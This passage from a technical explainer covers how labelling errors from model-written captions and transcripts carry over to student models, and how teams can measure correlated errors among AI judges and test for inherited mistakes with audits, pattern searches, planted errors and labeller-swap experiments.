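A fixed test set causes the same problem if its answers contain the labeller's errors. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong, as long as the same errors were in both the training and validation data. A team that sets aside some of its model-written labels as a test set risks overestimating its model's performance in the same way.

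Label errors can also reinforce mistakes the student already makes, as in the confirmation bias described earlier. *SIMIT* (2026), which trains vision-language models on examples they generate themselves, therefore measures label errors separately for questions the model already gets right and those it gets wrong.

### Measuring whether two models err alike

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from error consistency, a measure that other researchers developed to compare image classifiers with people:

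k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors are independent. In the example above, c_exp is 0.62. Independent errors give k = 0. The last row gives k = (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.74, the highest value these two accuracies allow.

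For multiple-choice questions, k has the drawback of counting two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, keeps the first formula but replaces its two terms:

c_obs = average over all questions of Σᵢ p₁(i) p₂(i)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are their average probabilities for the correct option, and n is the number of options. With four options and averages of 0.7 and 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58.

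The researchers sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes on both tests. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. These models are all more than a year old, but the work on panels below shows that newer models' errors are also strongly correlated.

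Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers describe this as a bias towards similar models, but judges would produce the same pattern if they failed to recognise mistakes they would make themselves.

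Goel and colleagues also found, across 12 pairs of text models and 15 tasks, that students gained more from a labeller's answers on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. In the audio experiment described earlier, however, labels from the student's own language model worked best, possibly because familiar wording mattered more there. All of Goel and colleagues' results are correlations, and proving that similarity is the cause would require making a model less similar without changing its ability.

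### Weaker students gain and stronger ones lose

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, treated one model's multiple-choice answers as correct and marked other models against them. The judging model never received the other models' answers, so it couldn't favour any model's style.

Judges still inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same base architecture. They tended to underrate stronger models. The error in a student's score is

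share with the same wrong answer − share where the student is right and the judge is wrong

A weaker student makes many mistakes that can match the judge's, so these matches can account for a large share of its score. A perfect student makes no mistakes, so its score equals the judge's accuracy. This kind of judge is therefore least useful for a student that has become better than its labeller.

Models often choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for company and, on the larger leaderboard, for architecture and size.

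A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This suggests a link between the two models, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship.

### Shared errors that a consistency check cannot detect

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of similarity. Two models each decide whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

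p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent and about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3. The overlap can be at most 5%, however correlated the errors are.

Choosing a judge from another model family can make its errors less correlated with those of the model it checks, but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8%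 to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An unrelated but less accurate judge may therefore let through as many errors as a related one.

Measuring these rates normally requires correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues find some errors without them by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as one that puts 61 below 72 and one that puts it above. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they must share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

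Suppose two models evaluate 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds them. In the other four, both reject the true claim, which the researchers call a shared flip. The verdicts in a shared flip are consistent, so on their own they look the same as two correct answers.

Perception models may often inherit errors that the judge shares. If the labeller and the judge both mistake a wing mirror for a handbag, both will accept "there is a handbag" and reject "there is no handbag", so neither contradicts itself. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, a check for such contradictions found between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their output, depending on the dataset. The check finds fewer errors when models are trained to answer opposite claims consistently, because those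 models rarely contradict themselves.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) gives a short proof that comparing outputs in other ways has a similar limit. If each model's answer is the truth plus a shared error plus an error of its own, subtracting one answer from the other cancels both the truth and the shared error. Suppose a car park contains three limousines, and two captioners both miss the one behind a tree. Both write "two", so the difference is zero. If one of them also mistakes a van for a limousine, it writes "three". The counts now differ only because of the van, and "three" is correct even though it looks like the outlier.

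### Why more judges add little

Suppose every judge on a panel is wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides. The table compares judges whose errors are independent with judges that all fail on the same 10% of questions and make the rest of their errors independently.

| Judges | Panel's error rate, independent errors | Panel's error rate, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
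| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

Adding judges removes almost all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. The caption-scoring panel in the previous section has the same limit.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

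The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But when Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed, most of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges remained.

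*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, although a vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that a whole panel is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that if all models are wrong on a share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of them. On open-ended questions, estimates of β based on the correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. For one set of science questions, β was close to zero in multiple-choice form but not when models had to write the answer. Captioning and transcription also require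 models to write the answer, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all captioners or recognisers fail together.

### Shared mistakes about images

Most of this evidence comes from text, but *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the same effect in 17 vision-language models from eight families. The models answered questions about everyday pictures (VQAv2), text in pictures (TextVQA) and relations between objects (GQA). The vote in the table gives more weight to more accurate models.

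| Test | Best single model | Vote of 17 models | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 2.9 |
| TextVQA | 82.9% | 85.9% | 3.6 |
| GQA | 64.3% | 64.0% | 2.5 |

Voting helped noticeably only with reading text, where the models' errors were least correlated. On VQAv2, two models' results had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Some of this correlation probably comes from ambiguous questions. VQAv2 scores each answer against those of ten people, so a question people disagree on lowers every model's score.

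On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the vote was wrong. Giving each model family one vote corrected about a quarter of these cases but caused enough errors on other questions to lower the overall score slightly.

These correlations show that models fail on the same questions, but not that they give the same wrong answer. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested for a specific shared mistake. The researchers searched a web collection for pictures in which PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, reported an object that an object detector could not find. Some of these errors follow obvious associations, such as that between a mountainside and a ptarmigan, a bird that lives there. The researchers then tested other models on the same 99,300 pictures.

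| Model | Image encoder | Language model | Also saw the missing object | Saw objects that were there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | CLIP | Vicuna | 60% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Vicuna | 49% | 87% |
| Prismatic | SigLIP | Vicuna | 44% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Llama 3 | 26% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Its own | Qwen2 | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | Its own | Llama 3.1 | 9% | 80% |

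Models can share these mistakes without sharing any components. Although PaliGemma has a SigLIP encoder, the Prismatic model with SigLIP repeated fewer of PaliGemma's mistakes than the Prismatic model with CLIP did. Part of the difference comes from the CLIP version's general tendency to output "yes", since it also recognised more of the objects that were present.

Shared parts may still add to the overlap. The Prismatic model with CLIP and Vicuna has the same type of encoder and language model as one version of LLaVA-NeXT. It repeated that version's mistakes on 64% of pictures from the same kind of search, and PaliGemma's on 60%. When Augustin and colleagues searched with artificial images designed to fool one particular model, the figures were 59% for LLaVA-NeXT and 49% for PaliGemma.

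Mistakes can also coincide because models answer without using the relevant part of the picture. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the area each question was about and measured how much six models' answers changed. When blurring a picture had little effect on one model, it tended to have little effect on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 within model families and 0.37 across them. In a sample of 83 such pictures, the models' image encoders registered the blur, but the most probable answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Ignoring the picture doesn't always produce an error, but Zhang shows six examples where three models were all wrong with more than 99% confidence. Even a judge with a different image encoder may miss such mistakes.

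Small differences in similarity between image models are hard to interpret. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated a well-known comparison of image classifiers with people, and every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. None of these image studies trained the same student on labels from different labellers, so they don't show how many of the shared mistakes come from the labels.

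### Shared mistakes about speech

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared two systems that answer questions about speech. Ultravox, which contains the language model Llama-3.1-8B, takes the audio directly. The other system transcribes the audio with Whisper and passes the text to the same Llama model. The table shows how often the two systems gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

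| Task | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 96% | 33% |
| Common-sense question | 85% | 25% |
| Speaker's emotion | 68% | 17% |

For 81% of the shared errors about news stories, the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. Errors overlapped less when the two systems contained different language models. A judge that transcribes the recording separately but has the student's language model would therefore accept most of these wrong answers. The first two tasks used synthetic voices, and all three tested understanding more than transcription.

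*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) examines transcription by eleven speech recognisers. Systems with similar error rates often made different errors. For example, some left out many whispered words that others transcribed. But all eleven made some of the same kinds of error, including on Saudi and Emirati Arabic. Comparing two recognisers' transcripts would reveal many of the missing whispered words, but would reveal the errors in Arabic only where the two wrote different wrong words.

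## Testing a dataset and a student for inherited errors

To show that a student inherited an error, a team needs evidence that the labels contain the error, that the error follows a pattern, and that the student makes the error because of those labels. Each of these takes more work to establish than the one before. Reading a few hundred captions takes a day or two, while proving the cause requires training several students and comparing them. The team should therefore start with a human audit, then search the labels for patterns, and run training experiments only on patterns that people have confirmed. People have to do some of the checking at every stage, because a judge or filter may share the labeller's mistakes.

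### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, people compare a random sample of labels with the pictures or recordings they describe. Hochlehnert and colleagues audited 134 video captions and 134 audio captions from LAION-BVD. They classed an error in a video caption as minor if the caption was broadly correct but got a detail wrong, such as a colour or action, and as major if the caption substantially misrepresented the clip.

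| | Video captions | Audio captions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 106 (79.1%) | 106 (79.1%) |
| Minor error | 25 (18.7%) | 20 (14.9%) |
| Major error | 3 (2.2%) | 8 (6.0%) |
| 95% interval for major errors | 0.8% to 6.4% | 3.1% to 11.3% |

The last row shows how much the true rate could differ from the rate in the sample. It uses Wilson's formula, which works well for small counts:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

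Here p is the share of captions with a major error, n is 134, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The samples are too small to confirm Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that audio captioning is more prone to substantial errors than video captioning. If the 11 major errors had been equally likely to appear in either sample, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time. Detecting a real difference between 2.2% and 6.0% with 80% probability would take about 440 captions of each kind. Even then, the result would apply only to the two captioning models and prompts used to make this dataset.

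The audits are more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes to expect. Of the 28 faulty video captions, 17 had a wrong action, seven a wrong object and four a wrong scene. In the audio captions, the most common mistake was a wrong sound event (10 cases), followed by errors about speech (five) and music (four).

A random audit is a poor way to find a rare error that recurs. Suppose a labeller adds a false handbag to 60% of bus pictures, and one picture in 600 shows a bus. The error then affects one caption in 1,000, or 10,000 captions in a dataset of 10 million. A random sample of 134 captions has a 12.5% chance of including at least one of them and less than a 1% chance of including the two or more needed to notice a repetition. Checking 50 bus pictures would reveal about 30 false handbags on average, but the auditor would first have to suspect buses.

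### Searching for errors that recur

When labels come from a fixed list, such as bird species, a table of confusions on a human-labelled sample is a simple way to find patterns in the errors. Each entry pairs the right answer with the wrong one, for example a song sparrow labelled as a fox sparrow. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, collected such pairs for vision-language models on one set of images and checked whether they recurred on another. For birds and flowers, 94.2% of the wrong answers on the second set repeated a pair from the first, and the 100 most common pairs accounted for 45.5% of them.

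This works badly for free text. Only 3.0% of wrong answers to open questions repeated an exact pair, partly because the same mistake can appear in different words. A search through captions therefore has to group sentences by meaning.

Varma and colleagues' method, Symbal, does this without human captions. Its first stage looks for a recurring false statement, and its second looks for what the affected pictures have in common.

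1. **Find the false statement.** Software splits the captions into sentences and groups those with similar meanings. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, checks each sentence against its picture. A language model then names the common idea in the group with the most failures, such as "handbag".
2. **Find the visual feature.** Software takes the pictures whose captions contain a sentence from that group and sorts them by appearance. The checking model identifies the set of pictures in which the statement is most often false, and a language model names what they share, such as "bus".

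Grouping the failed sentences before summarising them makes Symbal much more accurate. In tests on photographs, its first five guesses included the right statement for 94.2% of datasets, but for only 65.3% when the researchers summarised all the failed sentences together. For the visual feature, the figure fell from 69.7% to 16.9%. A likely reason is that the checking model's occasional errors are spread over many groups, while a real pattern is concentrated in one.

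To test the whole method, Varma and colleagues planted errors in 420 datasets with reliable captions. For example, they added sentences about a handbag to captions of bus pictures that had no handbag. They counted a pattern as found if both the false statement and the visual feature were among the first five guesses. Symbal found 63.8% of the patterns. The best alternative, which gave a sample of the dataset to a large language model and asked for the pattern, found 17.1%.

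Symbal's average combines very different results. It found 69.7% of the patterns in photographs but only 28.3% of those in chest X-rays. With a single guess, it found 49.2% and 6.7%, respectively. Real captions may also be harder to search than the test data, because they can contain many kinds of error at once. Every test dataset contained a planted pattern, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often Symbal reports a pattern that isn't there.

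### Handbags near buses, tablecloths on tables

Varma and colleagues also applied Symbal to captions that real models wrote for COCO pictures and to 10,000 captions from ShareGPT4V. They then checked each suspected pattern by comparing how often the false statement occurred with and without the visual feature.

| Captions | False mention | Visual feature | How many times as often with the feature |
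|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Handbag | Bus | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Television | Desk | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Television | Computer monitor | 22.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Text | Sign | 4.6 |
| AyaVision-8B | Vase | Couch | 17.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | White tablecloth | Table | 17.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | Printer | Computer monitor | 121 |

Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 add nonexistent televisions when describing pictures of computer desks, so using a larger language model did not remove the error. The two versions have the same training data and image encoder, so the error could come from either the data or the encoder.

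An error with a high ratio can still be rare. A false printer could be 121 times as likely near a monitor but appear in only a few per cent of those captions, if it almost never appears elsewhere. Whether a student learns to repeat an error depends more on how often the error occurs when the feature is present than on the ratio.

The researchers' check of their own method allows an estimate of that rate for handbags. Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged which statements were false for the figures in the table, so a person also judged the LLaVA-1.5-7B captions for all 215 bus pictures. The two agreed on 96.3% of captions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa has the same form as the error-consistency formula in the previous section, and solving it for the agreement expected by chance gives about 73%. If the person and the model flagged similar numbers of captions, each flagged about 16%.

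That makes about 34 false handbags near buses among more than 4,000 captions, so a random audit of 134 captions would include about one of them. At a rate of 16%, a student that outputs only the most probable text might leave the handbag out. But the rate may be much higher for some bus pictures, such as those of crowded stops, and the student could learn the mistake from those.

The human check covers only one pattern, and only the pictures with a bus. The checking model may also share errors with some of the captioners. LLaVA-OneVision contains a Qwen language model, so a checker from outside the Qwen family would have been safer for its captions.

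Finding a pattern in the captions does not show that students learn it. Varma and colleagues say students probably do, but they did not train any to test this. Developers who train on model-written captions may not know either. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) describes a model whose training targets are numerical summaries of captions. Summarising weakens the effect of a single wrong word, but the paper warns that "systematic hallucinations, omissions and semantic biases" can still reach the student, and that its results do not measure this.

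### Planting a known error

One way to test whether a student inherits errors is to add known errors to the labels and see how a student trained on them behaves. In an early example, *The Effect of Data Corruption on Multimodal Long Form Responses*, Kaplan, Roger and colleagues (2024) took 213,000 long image captions, hid each word with a probability of one half, and had Google's Gemini fill the gaps without seeing the images. They then fine-tuned copies of the same vision-language model on mixtures of original and altered captions.

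Altering a small part of the captions made the student's long descriptions significantly worse but had relatively little effect on its short and multiple-choice answers. A team that tested such a student only with short questions could therefore miss most of the damage.

The altered captions were cruder than typical labelling errors. In one, a woman using a laptop in a wheat field became a woman reading a book with her feet on a keyboard. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) notes that errors planted without access to the image are often physically implausible or easy to spot from the text alone. To address this, one model plants errors, GPT-5.2 tries to find them from the caption alone, and the first model then revises them to make them harder to detect. A team planting errors can use the same check to avoid testing its student on implausible captions.

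*Corrupted but Not Broken* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by having fewer correct ones. The researchers trained a model with the LLaVA-1.5 architecture on 100,000 instruction examples, after using GPT-4o to replace up to 60% of the answers with wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained models with the wrong-answer examples removed. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks.

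| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 correct | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 wrong | 39.1 |
| The 40,000 correct ones alone | 59.3 |

Removing the 60,000 examples lowered the score by only 2.4 points, so the wrong answers themselves account for about 20 of the 22.6 points lost. Yes-or-no questions may explain part of this large effect. They have only one wrong answer, so when 60% of the answers are wrong, the wrong answer is more common than the right one.

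The errors mostly harmed answers in the same format as the corrupted examples. When Gou and colleagues corrupted every type of example except short answers to questions about pictures, the model did about as well on short-answer questions as one trained on clean data. The same was true of multiple-choice questions and conversations, although all three types cover similar visual content. Disabling 1.4% of the corrupted model's weights, chosen because they mattered for wrong answers and not for right ones, raised its average score from 39.1 to 57.1, so the model had evidently kept most of its ability to interpret pictures.

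The trained student can also help find wrong labels. Gou and colleagues showed their corrupted models each training example and asked whether the answer was correct. Models with at least 3 billion parameters usually separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a cleanly trained model's loss did, but the smallest, with 0.5 billion, benefited much less. This check is less likely to catch mistakes that the student would have made before training.

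Neither experiment tied the planted error to a visual feature, as a real systematic error would be. Testing that requires at least three versions of the same labels:

- **Clean.** The labels contain no planted error.
- **Scattered.** A false object, such as an umbrella, appears in randomly chosen captions.
- **Patterned.** The same number of false umbrellas appears, but only in captions of pictures with a fire hydrant.

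If students learn patterns and average away random errors, the third student should mention umbrellas near hydrants much more often than the other two. The planted object should be one the student rarely invents on its own. Varying the share of hydrant captions with an umbrella, for example from 10% to 70%, would also show how strong a pattern has to be before the student repeats it. Varma and colleagues' datasets already contain patterned errors of three strengths, but the photograph sets have only 4,349 images each, which may be too few to train a student well.

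### Swapping the labeller

Planting shows that a student can learn a certain kind of error. To find out whether it learned an error that its actual labeller makes, a team can train a second student on labels from another model and hold everything else fixed. Both students should start from the same weights and train on the same inputs in the same order, with labels of similar length. If labeller A mentions false handbags near buses and labeller B doesn't, the effect of the swap is

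[ A(bus) − B(bus) ] − [ A(other) − B(other) ]

where A(bus) is how often A's student mentions a false handbag on new bus pictures, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The second bracket removes any general difference in how readily the two students mention handbags.

Without the second student, a tester could easily blame the labels for an error the student would have made anyway. A student's image encoder or language model may already link buses with handbags. If both students make the mistake equally often, new labels are unlikely to correct it.

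Chance differences between training runs can also look like an effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues trained a video encoder five times on each of two dataset sizes. On one test of matching videos with captions, the larger dataset appeared to raise the score by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.78 to 1.66. A swap test therefore needs several runs for each labeller.

Swapping one labeller for another may change more than the visible content of the labels if one of them is closely related to the student. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a language model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats.

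*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that this can affect how a model responds to pictures. Its teachers were copies of the student's base model, given an instruction describing a trait, such as a preference for owls. The instruction shifted the teachers' responses to unrelated pictures towards the trait. Students trained only on numbers the teachers generated showed 13% to 46% of that shift, even though an audit of those numbers would have found nothing wrong.

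Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The vision experiments also used planted preferences, so they don't show that a captioner's mistakes about handbags pass to a student this way. A team can avoid the complication by comparing two labellers that are both unrelated to the student. If the actual labeller is related, the team can use the control in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where a second student trains on the same kind of data from a version of the teacher without the trait.

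### Scoring against human references

The students in these experiments need a test that doesn't depend on the labeller or related models. This requires new inputs with references written by people who haven't seen a model's labels for them, because someone who has read a label may think they see or hear whatever it mentions.

The new inputs must not appear in the training data. Hochlehnert and colleagues matched video addresses and found that 5.5% of the source videos in one standard test, and 6.3% in another, were also in their training set. Removing these videos changed scores by at most 0.4 points, but the effect could be larger in a test of a few hundred pictures chosen for a particular error.

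References also have to be complete enough to reveal a false statement. When Varma and colleagues gave Symbal the human captions of COCO pictures as references, the share of planted patterns it found fell from 69.7% to 51.9%. They suggest that COCO captions say too little, since a brief caption may not mention a handbag that is in the picture. With radiologists' reports as references, the share for X-rays rose from 28.3% to 48.3%. To check a suspected error, asking people directly whether the picture contains a handbag is more reliable than using a general caption.

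Tests should have the student both describe the input and answer questions about it, because the two can give different results. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) altered a vision-language model's internal activity to introduce the idea of an object that wasn't in the picture. When asked whether the object was there, the model said yes for 12% to 19% of pictures, up from 7% before the alteration, but unrelated alterations had a similar effect. None of the model's captions mentioned the object before the alteration and up to 87% did afterwards, while unrelated alterations never made a caption mention it. The experiment altered a model directly instead of training it on bad labels, but it shows that a yes-or-no test can miss an error that is obvious in captions.

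The test set should include some inputs for which the correct response is an empty output or a refusal. A speech recogniser should write no words for silence or music, though Whisper often does, and a chatbot should decline to read a sign that is too blurred. According to Zhao and Yu, about 32% of the questions in VizWiz, a standard set of everyday questions about pictures, are unanswerable.

People need to decide which inputs a model should decline to answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) combines video, sound and text about the same subject, then replaces one or more of them with material about something else. Human annotators judged that the model should decline to answer in about 98% of cases when all three were replaced, but in at most 4% when one original remained, because it usually still contained the answer.

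The test also needs similar inputs that do contain something to label, such as quiet speech or a partly hidden handbag, to catch a student that has only learned to output less.

### A test plan for a small team

Suppose two people have 200,000 street photographs captioned by labeller A, and a machine with eight GPUs. They want to know whether their student is learning mistakes from the captions. The results below are invented.

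Auditors compare 300 random captions with the pictures and find 12 major errors, a rate of 4% with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 6.9%. At two minutes per caption, the audit takes 10 hours.

**Search.** They run a method like Symbal on 10,000 captions, using a checking model unrelated to labeller A. It flags captions that mention nonexistent handbags in pictures with buses. To check this, they pick 300 pictures without handbags, 150 with a bus and 150 without. A's captions mention a handbag in 45 of the bus pictures (30%) and six of the others (4%). Labeller B, from an unrelated model family, mentions a handbag in about 4% of each group.

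**Train.** They prepare three sets of captions for the same photographs and train three students on each, with different random seeds:

- A's captions.
- B's captions, written with the same prompt and to a similar length.
- A's captions with two planted errors. Of the 4,000 pictures with a fire hydrant, 1,200 get a false umbrella, which matches the 30% rate of the handbag error. Another 1,200 pictures, chosen at random, get a false kite.

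Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 213,000 captions in about an hour on eight GPUs. At that speed, training the nine students would take about nine hours.

To score the students, the team collects 600 new photographs: 200 with a bus, 200 with a hydrant and 200 with neither. Both people confirm that none contains a handbag, an umbrella or a kite. Any mention of these objects is therefore an error, and a word search that includes synonyms such as "purse" can count the errors without a judge. The table shows the average for the three students in each group.

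| Training captions | False handbags, bus pictures | False handbags, pictures with neither | False umbrellas, hydrant pictures | False kites, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| A with planted errors | 27% | 5% | 24% | 1% |

The effect of the swap is (26 − 9) − (5 − 4), or 16 percentage points. With 200 pictures in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 8 to 24 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. A's captions therefore probably caused most of the false handbags near buses. The 9% rate among B's students probably has another source, such as the model all the students started from.

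The umbrella results show that the experiment can detect a pattern of this strength. If the students had not learned the umbrella pattern, a small difference in handbags would have meant little, because the training might have been too short for them to learn any pattern. The kite results show that the same number of errors does little harm when they are scattered.

The team can now replace the captions of the bus pictures with B's, or have people correct them, and train a new student. Before accepting the new student, the team should also test it on 100 bus pictures that do contain a handbag, because a student that never mentions handbags would get a perfect score on the other 600.

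The same plan works for a speech recogniser that transcribes applause as "thank you". The team groups the transcripts by repeated phrase, listens to clips with and without applause, and trains students on transcripts from two labellers. It then tests the students on new recordings of applause alone, for which the correct transcript is empty, and on recordings of someone saying "thank you" while the audience claps.
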